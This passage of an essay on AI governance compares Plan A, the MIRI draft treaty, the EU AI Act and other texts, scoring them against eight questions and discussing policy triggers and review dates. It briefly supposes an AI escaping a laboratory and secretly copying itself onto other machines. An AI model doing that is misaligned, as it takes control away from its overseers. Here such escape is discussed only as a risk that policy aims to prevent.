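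*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of Kokotajlo's interview with Luisa Rodriguez, puts the initial monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion and later monitoring at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Two other requirements are harder to accept than the expense. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, which would let foreign competitors catch up. Each country would also have to let the other destroy the data centres it built after the deal, either by fitting them with remote kill switches or by building them abroad. In one version, the Americans build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's data centres without bombing its territory.

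This is meant to deal with a danger the plan itself creates. Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, and if the deal collapsed, both countries could race again with ten or a hundred times the computing power. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder", according to *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of open questions. The project wants to explore restricting the supply of chips and leaving research methods freer as one remedy.

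Plan A and the MIRI treaty have much in common, including the need to find nearly every AI chip on Earth, but they differ on how long a pause can last. Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a pause of decades, because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. The AI Futures Project expects any pause to break down eventually, as arms control treaties have, and worries about cheating. It estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it started hiding it a year before the deal. Alexander reports that a secret project of about that size would need more than a decade to become decisive, which sets a rough deadline for finishing the safety work.

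The proposals also differ on secrecy. The AI Futures Project wants training methods published so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices. Scher and colleagues would make it illegal to share the most dangerous kinds of research, because any hidden laboratory could use a published shortcut. Both concerns are reasonable, but openness makes most sense while a dangerous system still needs a huge data centre, and becomes reckless once such a system can be built without one.

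The sharpest criticism of Plan A is that it barely explains how the two countries would settle a dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way. The critic asks why either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without a better procedure. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but the warning of an AI takeover might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

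A member of the Plan A team replied that they had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better design, and thought that openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even without one. That is a fair defence of the plan as a general direction, but a government could not sign it as it stands. The MIRI draft handles this problem better because it settles what happens when the two sides disagree. If either country's inspectors refuse a training run, it doesn't go ahead.

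The bargain may be impossible. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that it would give China access to American methods and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Even Anthropic, one of the companies that warn most about AI, argues in *2028 AI leadership* for keeping America ahead through chip controls, which shows how strong the resistance could be.

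Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects slower American progress to slow China too, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories depend partly on extracting American innovations, though it draws the opposite conclusion. If both are right about that dependence, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than its politicians fear. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," he told Axios' *First look* (2026).

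### Four texts against the eight questions

The table below scores the texts as written. A 2 means an official could act on the answer, a 1 means the answer is missing something important, and a 0 means there is no answer.

| | Bletchley Declaration | White House accord, with its later dates | EU AI Act | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1: names catastrophic harm, sets no limit | 1: working controls, no acceptable level of risk | 1: less "systemic risk", no acceptable level | 2: no superintelligence, with limits on training |
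| Who acts | 1: all signatories, nobody in the lead | 2: six companies, with teams, auditors and board committees | 2: developers and the European Commission | 2: a US–China council, a technical body and national agencies |
| Power | 0: none | 0: voluntary | 2: fines, and removal from the market | 2: national bans, sanctions and, finally, force |
| Money | 0: none | 1: companies pay, no amount | 1: the EU pays its officials, the act fixes no sum | 1: council members pay, no amount |
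| By when | 1: only a next meeting | 1: dates for hiring auditors, none for finishing audits | 2: dates for duties and for fines | 1: five days to answer an accusation, no dates for the steps before signing |
| Trigger | 0: none | 0: no test result stops a model | 1: 10²⁵ operations trigger an assessment, nothing triggers an automatic halt | 2: approval at 10²², a ban at 10²⁴ |
| Compliance | 0: none | 1: auditors, who may report in private | 1: officials can test models, perhaps not before release | 2: inspectors, chip tracking and intelligence |
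| End | 0: none | 0: none | 1: a developer can argue that its model no longer qualifies | 1: suggested conditions, no agreed test |
| Total out of 16 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 13 |

The totals weight every element equally, although some matter more than others, and another reader might move several marks by a point. The order would probably stay the same. The higher a text scores, the harder it is to get governments to agree to it. Twenty-eight countries and the EU accepted the text that scores 3, and no country has signed the one that scores 13. A high score means that officials would know what to do if their governments adopted the text. The score doesn't measure whether the aim is wise, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could give the MIRI draft 13 and still vote against it.

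None of the four proposals scores 2 for money or for an ending. Money would be easier to add, because an ending depends on science that doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once safety researchers have years of proven success and broadly agree on their methods, and there is strong protection against misuse. They leave the details open, and their draft would require both the United States and China to agree that it was time.

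### What legislators could settle soon

Legislators decide who acts, under what power, with what money and by what date in almost every bill they pass, so they could close most of those gaps within a year or so if they wanted to. Britain could use the cyber security bill that is already before Parliament. An invented clause shows how little text it would take:

Once the AI Security Institute finds that a model can carry out a hacking task that would take an expert 160 hours, nobody may sell the model in Britain until an assessor chosen by the institute has confirmed that its safeguards work. The institute receives £20 million a year for this and must give its answer within 30 days. A company that breaks the rule pays up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and inspectors may examine its records. The rule lapses after three years unless Parliament renews it.

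That answers all eight questions for one danger in one market. It would do nothing about a model that escaped from a laboratory in California before anyone tried to sell it.

Several smaller measures would help under almost any of the rival plans. Kokotajlo recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips and building expertise inside government. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for companies to disclose more about their research, and notes that as recently as 2020 OpenAI published details of how it trained GPT-3. A legislature could require such disclosure without deciding whether extinction is likely.

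Kokotajlo also suggests making companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research. This would slow the automation of AI research directly, but inspectors would first need a way to tell the two uses apart. Alexander expects suitable monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. Legislators can fund that work now, but passing a law can't complete it, produce a reliable proof of safety, or make a rival state admit inspectors.

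A national law can still be the first step in an international plan. An essay in *Persuasion* proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then seek an agreement with other countries. It argues for acting quickly because better methods and smaller, more efficient chips may soon make superintelligence projects too small to monitor. Advocates of a ban and advocates of a slowdown therefore both have a reason to start with domestic law, though they want very different laws.

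### Planning before the facts are in

A detailed plan made early will be wrong somewhere. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and admit that a new way of building AI with less computing power could make their treaty much harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project describes the 2030s year by year, which nobody can do accurately.

A more serious worry is that a plan for the wrong future could do harm. Some researchers expect AI to remain a "normal technology", powerful but slow to change society. In a passage quoted in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, they argue that restricting who may build advanced AI would help against a superintelligence but would concentrate the market, which makes ordinary abuses worse. They argue that spreading AI widely would have the opposite effects, and they doubt that a compromise would work.

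Triggers avoid part of this disagreement, because people can agree on what to do in a future that only some of them expect. Another commenter, who doubts that superintelligence is coming, promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%, or if an AI escaped and secretly copied itself onto other machines. He added that this should satisfy anyone who expects rapid change, since they think at least one of these things will happen soon.

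They would be foolish to accept his list as it stands, because once an AI has escaped and hidden copies of itself, it is too late for an agreement to prevent that. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control everybody who could run it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker who helped write a treaty proposal compared waiting to driving towards a cliff in fog.

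A trigger therefore has to allow for the time a response takes. Suppose that a model becomes intolerable when it can complete a 160-hour hacking task, and that the state needs a year to recruit assessors and build safeguards. If the trigger is set at 160 hours, the safeguards will be a year late. At the rate Narayan reported, the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every five months, or grows about fivefold in a year, so work must begin when models reach about 30 hours. If the doubling time shortens to three months, work must begin at 10 hours.

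Even a well-chosen trigger can miss a danger that nobody thought to measure, so plans also need review dates. The MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years. At Narayan's rate, the tasks would become nearly 150 times longer between conferences. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may have to shrink, and they let the head of the treaty's technical body tighten some limits immediately in an emergency.

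A plan must also specify what happens if a review ends in deadlock. Under the treaty's emergency rule, a limit expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either Washington or Beijing could end it by refusing to agree. But the treaty's permanent limits stay in force until both governments agree to change them.
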